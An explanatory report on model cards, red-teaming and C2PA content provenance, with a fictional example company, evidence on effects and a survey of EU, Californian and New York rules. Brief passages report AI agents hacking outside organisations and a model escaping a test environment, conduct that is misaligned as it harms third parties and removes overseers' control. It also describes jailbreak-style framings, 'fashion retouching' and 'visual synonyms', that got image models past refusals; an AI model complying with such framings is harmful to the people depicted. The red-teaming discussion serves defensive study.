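# Model cards, red-teaming and content provenance (C2PA): what they promise and what evidence shows about their effect

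## The three practices and what each promises

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use model cards, red-teaming and content provenance to inform people about their systems and to limit the harm those systems do. A model card is a structured document that a developer publishes with a model, covering its intended uses, training, test results and limitations. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm, so that the developer can find and fix the faults. Content provenance is information about where a piece of media came from and how it has changed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group, publishes an open technical standard for recording this information.

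Downstream harm is harm to people from the use or misuse of a model or its output after release. None of the three practices affects it directly. Each works through a series of steps, several of which depend on people who do not work for the developer.

### One release, from testing to publication

Suppose a company called Brindle has trained a model that takes in and produces both text and photographs. A user can ask what a street sign means, remove a stranger from a holiday photograph, or describe a scene and get a picture of it.

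Six weeks before launch, Brindle gives two dozen people access and asks them to make the model misbehave. Some are employees, and others are external testers (people or bodies outside the developer), including a lawyer, a nurse and a researcher who studies image abuse. The researcher finds that the model refuses a plain request to undress the woman in a photograph, but complies when she words the request as a fashion retouching job. Brindle trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter that checks finished pictures, and asks her to try again. She tries for two days without success.

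Brindle's staff then write the documentation. They explain that the model is for illustration and photo editing, that nobody should use it to read medical scans, and that it describes photographs taken in dim light less accurately. They also describe the retouching trick and the repair.

On launch day, a user asks for a picture of a flooded high street and posts it on a social network. Brindle's software has attached a signed record to the file identifying the picture as AI-generated, and has hidden a signal in the pixels. Whether viewers learn that AI made the picture depends on the network, their app, and what happened to the file before they saw it.

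### Model cards and informed choice

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed the model card as a one- to two-page record with a template of suggested sections. They wanted developers to make a model's intended uses clear so that people would not use it where it was unsuitable. If cards became standard, they wrote, "potential users can compare and contrast different models in a well-informed way". The intended readers included engineers building products on the model, policymakers, and people affected by the model's output, who might use the card to pursue remedies.

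Commercial developers now often publish a longer document, a system card, which also covers the safeguards around the model and the safety tests before release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis that over 100 experts helped prepare, describe publishing test results in a model card or system card as common practice. They class it as a part of risk governance that helps outsiders scrutinise a developer. Anthropic (2026), which publishes short model summaries alongside its system cards, offers readers a "clear understanding of how the models function", what they can do and how the company is addressing the risks.

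A model card can prevent harm only if someone writes it, it is accurate, and someone reads it and acts on it. A travel company might want to use Brindle's model to describe photographs to blind customers. If its engineers read the card's warning about dim light, they can choose another model or have a person check the night scenes, so a customer doesn't get a wrong description of a station platform. But Brindle might not have published a card, or might have tested only daylight photographs and so had no warning to give. The engineers might also never open the card, or read it and launch anyway because the contract is already in place.

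Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in the second step, which is that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever writes it. Research on older forms of disclosure is relevant to the other steps. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) analyse eighteen transparency policies, including nutrition labels and corporate financial reports. They argue that such policies must be accurate, keep ahead of disclosers looking for loopholes, and above all serve the needs of ordinary citizens. An earlier article, *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006), argues that disclosure works only when the information becomes part of the everyday decisions of both the people who use it and the organisations that disclose it.

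A model card can also have an effect before any outsider reads it. A team that must report error rates for older men, or for photographs in dim light, has to measure them first, and may then fix the problems it finds. Mitchell and colleagues hoped for this too. It still depends on honest measurement and a willingness to act, but not on a diligent customer.

### Red-teaming and faults fixed before release

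The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines artificial intelligence red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compares it to a bank hiring people to break into its own vault. The bank must first decide what kind of burglar it is worried about. Lockpicks would help a team imitating cat burglars but could expose a team trying to talk its way past the staff. AI testers make the equivalent decision in a threat model, which describes the system, the ways it might fail, and the people and circumstances involved. Brindle's threat model included a malicious user with a photograph of somebody else. Without that user in the model, the researcher on image abuse might not have taken part in the testing.

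Unlike a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, red-teaming lets testers change their attack after seeing how the model responds. Red-teaming is only one part of testing, and CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* warns regulators against using the term for all of it.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives four purposes for the practice from a developer's side: discovering new risks, stress-testing safeguards, bringing in specialist knowledge, and obtaining an independent assessment that reduces "real or perceived conflicts of interest". Its example of the second purpose resembles the Brindle case and shows the practice's basic promise, that testers will find faults before the public does. Testers of OpenAI's DALL-E image generator found that "visual synonyms" could get past its defences against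 sexually explicit pictures, and the company strengthened those defences before deploying the system.

In red-teaming, testers find a fault, the developer fixes it, and the developer changes the release if the fix does not hold. Finding faults depends heavily on which version testers can access. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish early versions without safeguards, versions with some or all of them, and the finished product after launch. Early access leaves more time for repairs, but testers are attacking a version the public will never use. Testing after launch covers the real product, but users already have it by then.

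The third step is easy to overlook. Brindle's researcher failed after trying for two days, in English, with the tricks she knew, but somebody else may try for a month in Portuguese. And if Brindle released an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, users could run it without the picture filter, which would remove half of the repair. The last step is a business decision. If the researcher had kept getting through, acting on that result would have meant postponing the launch or shipping without photo editing, and a test result cannot force Brindle to do either.

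This chain can work without anyone outside the company reading or noticing anything. That is an advantage over a model card, but it also means the public can't see most of the chain.

### Provenance and knowable origin

C2PA defines provenance as the facts about the history of a piece of digital content, such as an image, video, audio recording or document. Its standard records those facts in a manifest, which the software or device signs cryptographically so that later tampering can be detected. Each statement in a manifest, for example when a camera took a picture or whether an AI system made it, is called an assertion. Manifests are known publicly as Content Credentials.

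The C2PA coalition says it aims to let creators, publishers and consumers "verify the origins and history of digital content". In its explainer, a viewer receives a video full of alarming allegations and opens it in an app that reads Content Credentials. The app shows which organisation published the video and that nobody has altered it since signing, so the viewer can make a better-informed decision about whether to trust it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) makes a similar promise for the output of AI tools, saying that people should be able to find out where media comes from and so "interpret it with more confidence".

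C2PA makes a narrow promise. A valid manifest shows who signed a record and that nobody has tampered with it since. It does not show that the picture is true, and the coalition calls its technology "not a cure-all for misinformation". Using it is optional, so people can conclude little from a missing manifest. The explainer's answer to whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials begins with "Maybe".

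Watermarks and AI labels are both distinct from manifests. A watermark is a signal in the content itself, usually invisible, that software can detect later. OpenAI adds one to its images because a screenshot or a change of file format can destroy an attached manifest, while a watermark is more likely to survive. However, a manifest can hold far more detail. An AI label is the notice that a viewer sees. A platform may base it on a manifest, a watermark, or only the uploader's statement.

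Of the three practices, provenance depends on the most steps to have an effect. The tool must attach the mark, the mark must survive, an app or platform must show it, the viewer must notice it, and it must change what the viewer believes or does. The later steps resemble the communication–human information processing model of Wogalter and colleagues, a standard account of how safety warnings work. As *Eye movements and brain oscillations to symbolic safety signs with different comprehensibility* describes it, information passes from a source through a channel to a receiver, and a bottleneck at any stage can block the behaviour the warning was meant to produce.

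Labeling could fail at any of these points for Brindle's flood picture. The user could post a screenshot, which drops the manifest. The network could find the watermark but put the notice behind a menu. A viewer could scroll past the notice, or read it and share the picture anyway because it looks dramatic. A platform can also use a manifest to decide what to remove or demote, which doesn't depend on viewers noticing anything but does require the platform to act.

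Provenance addresses deception, but some images do harm even when they deceive no one. A fake nude with a perfect record of its origin still injures the woman in it. For this kind of abuse, Brindle has to rely on its refusals and its filter.

Each added step lowers a chain's chance of success, often by more than one might expect. As an invented example, suppose each step has an 80% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have. All four steps of a model card would then succeed about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and all five steps of provenance about 33% (0.8⁵). If any one step never succeeds, the whole chain fails, however reliable the other steps are.

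### Four outcomes that studies measure

Researchers who ask whether these practices "work" may be measuring adoption, quality, changed behaviour or changed harm. Adoption is whether people use the practice, and quality is how well they carry it out. Changed behaviour is whether anyone then acts differently, and changed harm is whether fewer people get hurt, or get hurt less badly.

| Outcome | Model card | Red-teaming | Provenance |
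|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Share of models with a card | Share of releases with a red-team exercise | Share of tools that attach a mark and of platforms that read it |
| Quality | Completeness and accuracy | Range and skill of the attacks, strength of the fixes | Resistance of the mark to loss and forgery |
| Changed behaviour | Buyers choose or use models differently | The developer repairs, delays or restricts the model | Viewers believe, check or share differently |
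| Changed harm | Fewer injuries from unsuitable uses | Fewer injuries from faults that testers could have found | Fewer people deceived to their cost |

A result in one row does not establish a result in the next. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) measured three of the rows separately on Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models. They measured adoption by counting how many models had a card, and one part of quality by checking which sections the developers had filled in. To measure behaviour, they wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, then compared weekly downloads before and after with those of similar models they left alone. Downloads do not measure harm, and it is unclear whether a rise or a fall would count as success, since a candid card should put some people off.

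Medicine has long dealt with the same problem in surrogate endpoints, which are measures such as cholesterol that stand in for what patients care about, such as heart attacks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the idea to AI testing. A surrogate supports a claim about the real endpoint only if it predicts that endpoint in the population concerned. Adoption, quality and behaviour are surrogates for harm, so they support claims about harm only if someone shows that they predict it.

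Different kinds of evidence bear on different rows of the table. Researchers can establish adoption and completeness by auditing published documents, but they need an independent check on the model to judge accuracy. Testing records show which faults testers found and what the developer did about them. According to Kaur, inferring from these records how a model will behave after release requires enough trials to separate a real difference from chance, test inputs that resemble actual use, and results that hold beyond the particular prompts tested. Security analysts can show that an attacker is able to strip or forge a mark, but not how often anyone does. Researchers can test whether marks survive and whether platforms display them by uploading marked files to real platforms and examining the results.

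Experiments on people provide the best evidence on belief and intention because random assignment isolates the effect of a label, though a participant judging posts in a survey has less at stake than someone deciding whether to flee a flood. Incident reports cover actual harm, but they seldom show what would have happened without the practice, and they never include the cases it prevented. The best evidence of measured effects on harm across a whole population may come from older disclosure and inspection schemes in other fields. How far those results apply to AI depends on whether a developer's customers can use a model card as easily as shoppers use a food label.

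## How the practices became expected and then partly required

Model cards, red-teaming and provenance began in separate communities, and for years all three were voluntary. Governments have since required parts of each, though the companies covered and the start dates differ.

### From proposals to voluntary commitments

"Model Cards for Model Reporting", a paper written mostly by Google researchers, proposed the model card at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. Google published cards for two of its image-recognition services later that year. The practice spread furthest through Hugging Face, where a model's card is the text file displayed on its main page. In 2022 the platform added a guidebook and a tool for writing cards, though people can still upload a model without a card. Commercial developers moved towards system cards. OpenAI released one for DALL-E 2 in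 2022 and another for GPT-4 in March 2023, and its competitors soon released similar documents.

Red-teaming dates back at least to the Cold War, when a US "red team" played the Soviet side in exercises. In the 1970s the US military had "tiger teams" break into its own computers, and security firms later sold this as a service. Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018, and OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts attack GPT-4 before releasing it. In August 2023, with White House backing, more than 2,000 people attacked eight language models at the hacker conference DEF CON.

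Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021. They wanted one technical standard to serve two earlier projects, Project Origin, which worked on signing news, and Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative. Image generators were still crude, and the main concern was doctored photographs and video. Google and OpenAI joined the steering committee only in 2024.

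In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House that covered all three practices. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to report publicly on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, and to develop provenance or watermarking systems for AI-made audio and images. The testing and reporting promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and there was no penalty for breaking any of the commitments.

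President Biden went further that October, ordering developers of the largest models to give the government their red-team results. The order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a common measure of the computing used to train a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York later wrote the same threshold into their own laws.

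### Documents and testing: the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform many tasks. Since 2 August 2025, their providers have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that put a model on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements unless the model falls into the Act's higher tier.

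That tier is for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their providers must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act does not require a public model card, and most of the documentation goes to regulators and business customers.

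A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission received in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet these duties. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies signed early, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act binds providers whether or not they sign the code.

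The Commission could not enforce any of this for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The EU's AI Office started with the mildest of its powers, sending providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. However, it is uncertain whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

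In November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In an open letter described in the same newsletter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to go on to evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary. The enforcement steps reported by late November were all requests for information.

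### Documents and testing: California and New York

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a transparency report with every new frontier model that states, among other things, the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments for each model, and say how far outside evaluators took part. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. Fines run up to $1 million per violation.

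Edwards (2025) pointed out in *California's newly signed AI law* that the law makes companies disclose their safety practices without requiring safety testing. However, a large developer has to follow the framework it publishes, so the testing it must do depends on what it promises. If it promises to red-team every model, skipping the exercise becomes a violation.

The law is also narrower than an earlier bill the governor vetoed in 2024. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's 2026 hacking incident, and that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, considered this a mistake.

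New York has enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The legislature passed one version in June 2025 and then replaced its text. The governor signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*. The act uses California's thresholds. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that every frontier developer must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while only large ones must register and publish a safety framework. The public cannot obtain the incident reports under the state's public records law.

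The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a developer can meet the act's reporting duty by putting the required information in a model card or system card, and may redact the report to protect trade secrets or security. The act therefore makes an existing practice a legal duty without requiring a new kind of document.

The registration requirement is stricter. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the statute, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced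 a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A similar law in Illinois also takes effect in 2027.

### Marking: the European Union

The rules on marking reach many more companies, because they have no threshold for computing power. Article 50 of the AI Act contains four duties, which the law firm Ropes & Gray divides between providers and deployers, the organisations that use a system. Providers of chatbots and similar systems must make sure people know they are dealing with AI. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect its origin. Deployers must tell people when using emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. They must also visibly label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest,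 though the text needs no label if a qualified person has reviewed it and could have changed or rejected it.

All four duties have applied since 2 August 2026, except that providers of generators already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output. That grace period has now ended, and a ban on "nudification" apps began the same day. A provider that fails to mark its output faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher.

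A second Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, fills in the technical detail. For images, audio and video it asks for two layers, digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. C2PA manifests are metadata of that kind. PPC Land (2026) goes through the rest:

- Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the Code accepts that detection may be less reliable for short passages.
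- They must offer a detector free of charge, with a limited exception for providers with fewer than a million monthly users.
- By 2 February 2027 they must have a way for their detection tools to work with other companies'.

Signing is voluntary. Signatories can point to the Code's measures to show that they comply, while other companies must demonstrate that their own methods are adequate, and authorities in different countries may judge those methods differently. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, 103 of them under the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, TikTok and xAI were not on the list.

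A company's absence from the list is weak evidence that it does not mark its output. For example, Adobe helped found C2PA, and in the post announcing Google's signature, Google's Karen Massin names Apple and ElevenLabs among the company's partners in spreading its SynthID watermark. A signature is also weak evidence that a company does mark its output, because it records an intention.

National authorities do most of the enforcement of Article 50, and many were slow to organise. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission their single contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Poland opened an enforcement office on 28 October. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), describes this office as the first that any member state has finished setting up. It also reports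 that the EU was still drafting common technical standards for marking when the grace period ended.

### Marking: California and China

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio made by generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), providers have had to embed a hidden record in all of this content since 2 August 2026, identifying the system and the date. They must also run a free public detector and give users the option of adding a visible notice. The act calls this notice a "manifest disclosure", but it is unrelated to a C2PA manifest.

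The duties expand from 1 January 2027. Large online platforms must then detect provenance data in what people post and show it to users, and sites that host AI systems may not knowingly offer systems that don't embed the hidden record. From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras and recorders must let buyers attach provenance data to what they capture.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. If a court treated one continuing failure as one violation a day, a full year would cost about $1.8 million. The European maximum is far higher for a company of Meta's size, since three per cent of Meta's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 alone is about $1.7 billion.

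In August the legislature was considering SB 1000, which would remove the act's million-user threshold and its duty to offer a visible notice. Morgan Lewis advised companies to check the bill's status before relying on the act's current terms.

California and the EU considered each other's rules when designing their own. According to LexBlog, California postponed the start of its AI transparency act from January to August 2026 to match the AI Act. The academics who chaired the EU Code's group on marking credited the Californian act with an "instrumental role" in shaping their rules, according to Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026).

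China's labelling measures took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025. They require AI services to put visible labels on content that might mislead people and to record its origin in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for that metadata and label content they find or suspect to be AI-made.

### Where the law requires the practice itself

The table separates legal requirements for companies to do something from requirements to disclose whether and how they did it. "Operations" refers to those used in training.

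| Rule | Who owes it | Applies from | Must do | Must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All providers, with some open-weight exemptions | 2 August 2025 | Keep documentation and a copyright policy | Model information to regulators and business customers; training-data summary to the public |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Providers of models presumed risky above 10^25 operations | 2 August 2025 | Red-team the model and reduce risks | Test records and serious incidents to regulators |
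| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations | 1 January 2026 | Large developers: follow their own framework | Public report on each model; incidents to the state |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers above 10^26 operations | 1 January 2027 | Large developers: register | Public report on each model; incidents to the state |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2026 (2 December for marking by older systems) | Mark output so software can detect it | Visible label on deepfakes and some text |
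| California AI Transparency Act | Providers above a million monthly users, later platforms and device makers | 2 August 2026, then 2027 and 2028 | Embed a hidden record and run a detector | Visible notice if the user wants one; platforms show provenance from 2027 |

The laws would require only some of these practices from Brindle, the invented company with the photo-editing model. Suppose Brindle trained the model with 10^24 operations, earns $80 million a year and has two million monthly users. If it launched in Europe and California in autumn 2026, it would have to mark every picture and give the public a detector. If the model counts as general-purpose, Brindle would also have to document it for European regulators. None of these laws would require Brindle to hire the researcher who found the retouching trick, or to publish a model card that mentions it.

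The user who posted the flood picture did not have to label it either, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, such as a private joke. Article 50 also does not require the social network to display the mark that Brindle attached. California's platform rule will cover the display of such marks from January 2027.

### The companies' objections and the regulators' case

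Google and Meta both signed the marking Code while criticising the rules around it. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) warned that more regulation could harm Europe's competitiveness while the technology was still evolving, and that too many overlapping labels would confuse people. Meta similarly complained about labels "overwhelming people". The objection about labels is serious for visible notices but much weaker for the hidden marks that Article 50 requires of providers, because viewers see those only if an app or platform displays them.

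Meta refused to sign the 2025 code, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it thought went beyond the AI Act, but it signed this one. The two decisions can be consistent because, as PPC Land points out, the 2025 code dealt with documentation, copyright and systemic risk, while this one deals with marking content.

Some in the industry would prefer fewer legal requirements. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes AI executives meeting President Trump in late September to endorse self-regulation, while California's governor was deciding on new bills that included a framework for independent AI audits.

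Regulators justify marking AI content as a way to prevent deception. In June 2026 the European Commission said that labels help people recognise AI content and so reduce "the risk of deception and manipulation". California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1000* (2026), cites deepfake pornography, scams and political disinformation. Marking is better suited to scams and disinformation than to deepfake pornography, which can do harm without deceiving anyone. Senator Becker, who sponsored the Californian act, concedes that transparency alone cannot prevent election misinformation and claims only that it gives voters and journalists another tool.

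The argument for disclosure laws such as SB 53 is that governments don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) warns that early rules may entrench policies that don't work, while late ones may leave people exposed. It proposes letting companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving governments the means to check it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

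Both arguments rely on the published documents as evidence for later decisions, so they hold only if those documents are accurate. The open letter to EU leaders in November called this the weak point even of the stricter European rules, whose most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify such claims, including how much computing power a provider used and its evaluation results.

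## What model cards and system cards disclose and omit

Researchers who audited model documentation found that hobbyists who upload models to Hugging Face usually describe how they trained them, but seldom what the models do badly. The largest AI companies, by contrast, publish long accounts of their safety tests and very little about their training data. The researchers measured what the documents contain, but did not test the models to see whether it was true.

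### The 2019 template

The template that Mitchell and colleagues proposed has nine sections: basic model details, intended uses, factors likely to affect performance, metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The section on intended uses also covers uses to avoid, an idea the team took from warning labels on food and toys.

The results section was unusual because Mitchell's team wanted it to report separate error rates for different groups of people, such as age groups or skin types, and for combinations of groups. Companies had released face-analysis software that made disproportionately many mistakes on darker-skinned women, and the problem became known only after people had used it.

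Error rates for combinations of groups matter because differences between them can cancel out in the averages. As an invented example, suppose Brindle tests whether its model recognises a smile, using 100 photographs each of younger women, older women, younger men and older men. The model gets 13 wrong for older women, 13 for younger men, and one for each of the other groups. The error rate is then 7% for women, men, younger people and older people alike, so a card that gave only those four rates would omit the thirteenfold difference between the combined groups. Mitchell and colleagues cite a real case with the same structure. In 1976 a court rejected a claim that General Motors discriminated against Black women, on the grounds that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black employees were men who worked in the factories.

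The template also let developers withhold some information. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that if developers could not share their training data, the card should at least describe how the data was distributed across the relevant groups. They did not expect companies to reveal proprietary training techniques.

### A system card from 2026

Companies often call their system cards "model cards", according to the glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is a typical recent example. Both names refer to one model, which Anthropic released to the public as Fable 5 with extra safeguards, and to a small number of vetted partners as Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards lifted.

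Mitchell's team intended model cards to be one or two pages long, but Anthropic's card has more than 300. About 120 of those pages cover alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends, and about 55 cover capabilities. Another 34 cover the model's own welfare, a topic that isn't in the 2019 template. The section on training data is less than a page long. In it, Anthropic lists web pages, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models, and explains how its web crawler behaves, but gives no total or breakdown of the data. The closest material to the template's results by group is about two pages on a demographic bias benchmark and a few pages of tests in different languages.

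A system card can also show how a model behaves inside a product. In one set of tests of Fable 5, another Claude model played a user talking about suicide or self-harm, following a script that Anthropic's policy experts had written. Fable 5 responded appropriately throughout 58% of these conversations through the API, the interface that other companies build on, and throughout 96% in Anthropic's own app. The app adds a system prompt, or standing instructions to the model, which Anthropic had updated before release to address these problems. A company building a support service on the API needs to know about this difference, and Anthropic advises such companies to add similar safeguards.

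An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had scored 70% through the API. The margins of error are 13 or 14 points, so the scores alone do not show a decline. But Anthropic's experts reviewed the conversations and judged the new model slightly weaker in this area.

### Cards on Hugging Face

Liang and colleagues took a snapshot of Hugging Face on 1 October 2022, when it hosted 74,970 models. Only 32,111 of them, about 43%, had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The team then used software to search each card for words that indicate particular sections.

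"Systematic Analysis of 32K AI Model Cards" found a training section in 74.3% of cards, a limitations section in 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. Only 2% covered environmental impact, and automated model-building tools had apparently written about 85% of those passages. Evaluation sections tended to give one score for a whole test set rather than the separate results for each group that Mitchell's team had asked for. Limitations sections could also be thin. Among the 100 most-downloaded models, 89% of these sections included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not intended for production use. The data predate ChatGPT, so these figures are out of date.

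*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 open-weight models with the most downloads in January 2026. Nearly all (99.6%) had a card, and 75.2% had fields specific to safety. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which sets out what people may and may not do with the model.

The figure for use policies depends heavily on a counting rule. Alibaba has published a policy for its Qwen models, but Chae and colleagues excluded it because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen made up 19.2% of the sample, so including it would have raised the total to about 40%. Their rule is reasonable, since a policy that users never see is unlikely to guide them. The figure for safety fields overstates how much is disclosed, because the researchers found that safety sections often contain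 only a general warning, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing any test or failure.

The two audits' findings appear to conflict on whether popular models have fuller cards. In Liang's data, cards for the 100 most-downloaded models averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards, and 39% of those top 100 cards had a limitations section. Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much a card covered safety and governance.

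Differences between the samples are part of the explanation. Liang and colleagues compared popular models with the whole platform, including thousands of models that few people download. Every model in the newer sample was popular, which leaves much less variation for downloads to explain. Sampling can't be the whole explanation, because Liang and colleagues found a difference even among popular models. Cards for the top 1,000 averaged 384 words, and 22.1% had a limitations section. The studies also used different measures, since Chae and colleagues counted keywords related to safety and governance rather than sections or total words.

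The developer probably explains much of the remaining variation between cards. Chae and colleagues found that cards from the same company resembled one another, with many safety terms in Meta's and Google's cards and few in Qwen's. If a handful of companies supply much of the sample and each has a house style, a model's downloads will be a poor predictor of what its card contains. Neither comparison shows whether better cards attract users. Liang and colleagues tested that directly in their download experiment.

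### Scores for companies and agents

Other audits score the developer instead of a single document. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies on 100 questions about how each builds, tests and distributes its flagship model. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by an average of 9.7 points.

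In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies scored an average of 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Overlap can inflate test results because the model may have seen the answers during training.

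The 17-point fall is a poor measure of how much less companies now disclose. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 questions, kept only nine unchanged, and made several of the rest stricter. They also added four companies new to the Index, all of which scored in the bottom half. Only seven companies prepared their own reports, compared with 14 in 2024, and companies that do so tend to score higher.

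Even so, some companies became more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the Index team, notes that Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4, and the company's score fell from 60 to 31. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld them in 2025.

Developers disclose even less about the safety of AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks, such as booking travel, with little supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a project led by Leon Staufer at Cambridge, covers the information available by the end of 2025 about 30 widely used agents. Thirteen of them operate with high autonomy, and developers disclose safety evaluations for only four of those, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures,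 study finds* (2026). Developers give no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no third-party test results for 23. Agents that browse the web are among the worst documented, with 64% of their safety fields in the index empty.

Some of these developers may have run tests without publishing them, and many rely on the documentation for the underlying model. Staufer objects that an agent's safety also depends on its tools, memory and planning, which the model's card doesn't cover. Anthropic's self-harm results support this objection, since changing the system prompt raised a score from 58% to 96%. A test of the bare model is therefore likely to be a poor predictor of the safety of a product that also adds tools and memory.

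### Why xAI scored 14 in one audit and about 80% in another

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) scored the documentation of 50 models in *AI Transparency Atlas* and put xAI among the most transparent developers, at about 80%. Their software searched the web for material on each topic, then three language models labelled the topic as detailed, mentioned or absent by majority vote. The evaluation cost less than $3 in total.

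The Atlas and the Index reward different disclosures, as this breakdown of the points available for each subject shows.

| Subject | Share of Index score | Share of Atlas score |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20% | 15% |
| Computing, energy and related tools | 9% | 5% |
| Risks, safety tests and safeguards built into the model | 10% | 49% |
| Who uses the model, for what, and with what effect | 12% | 0% |
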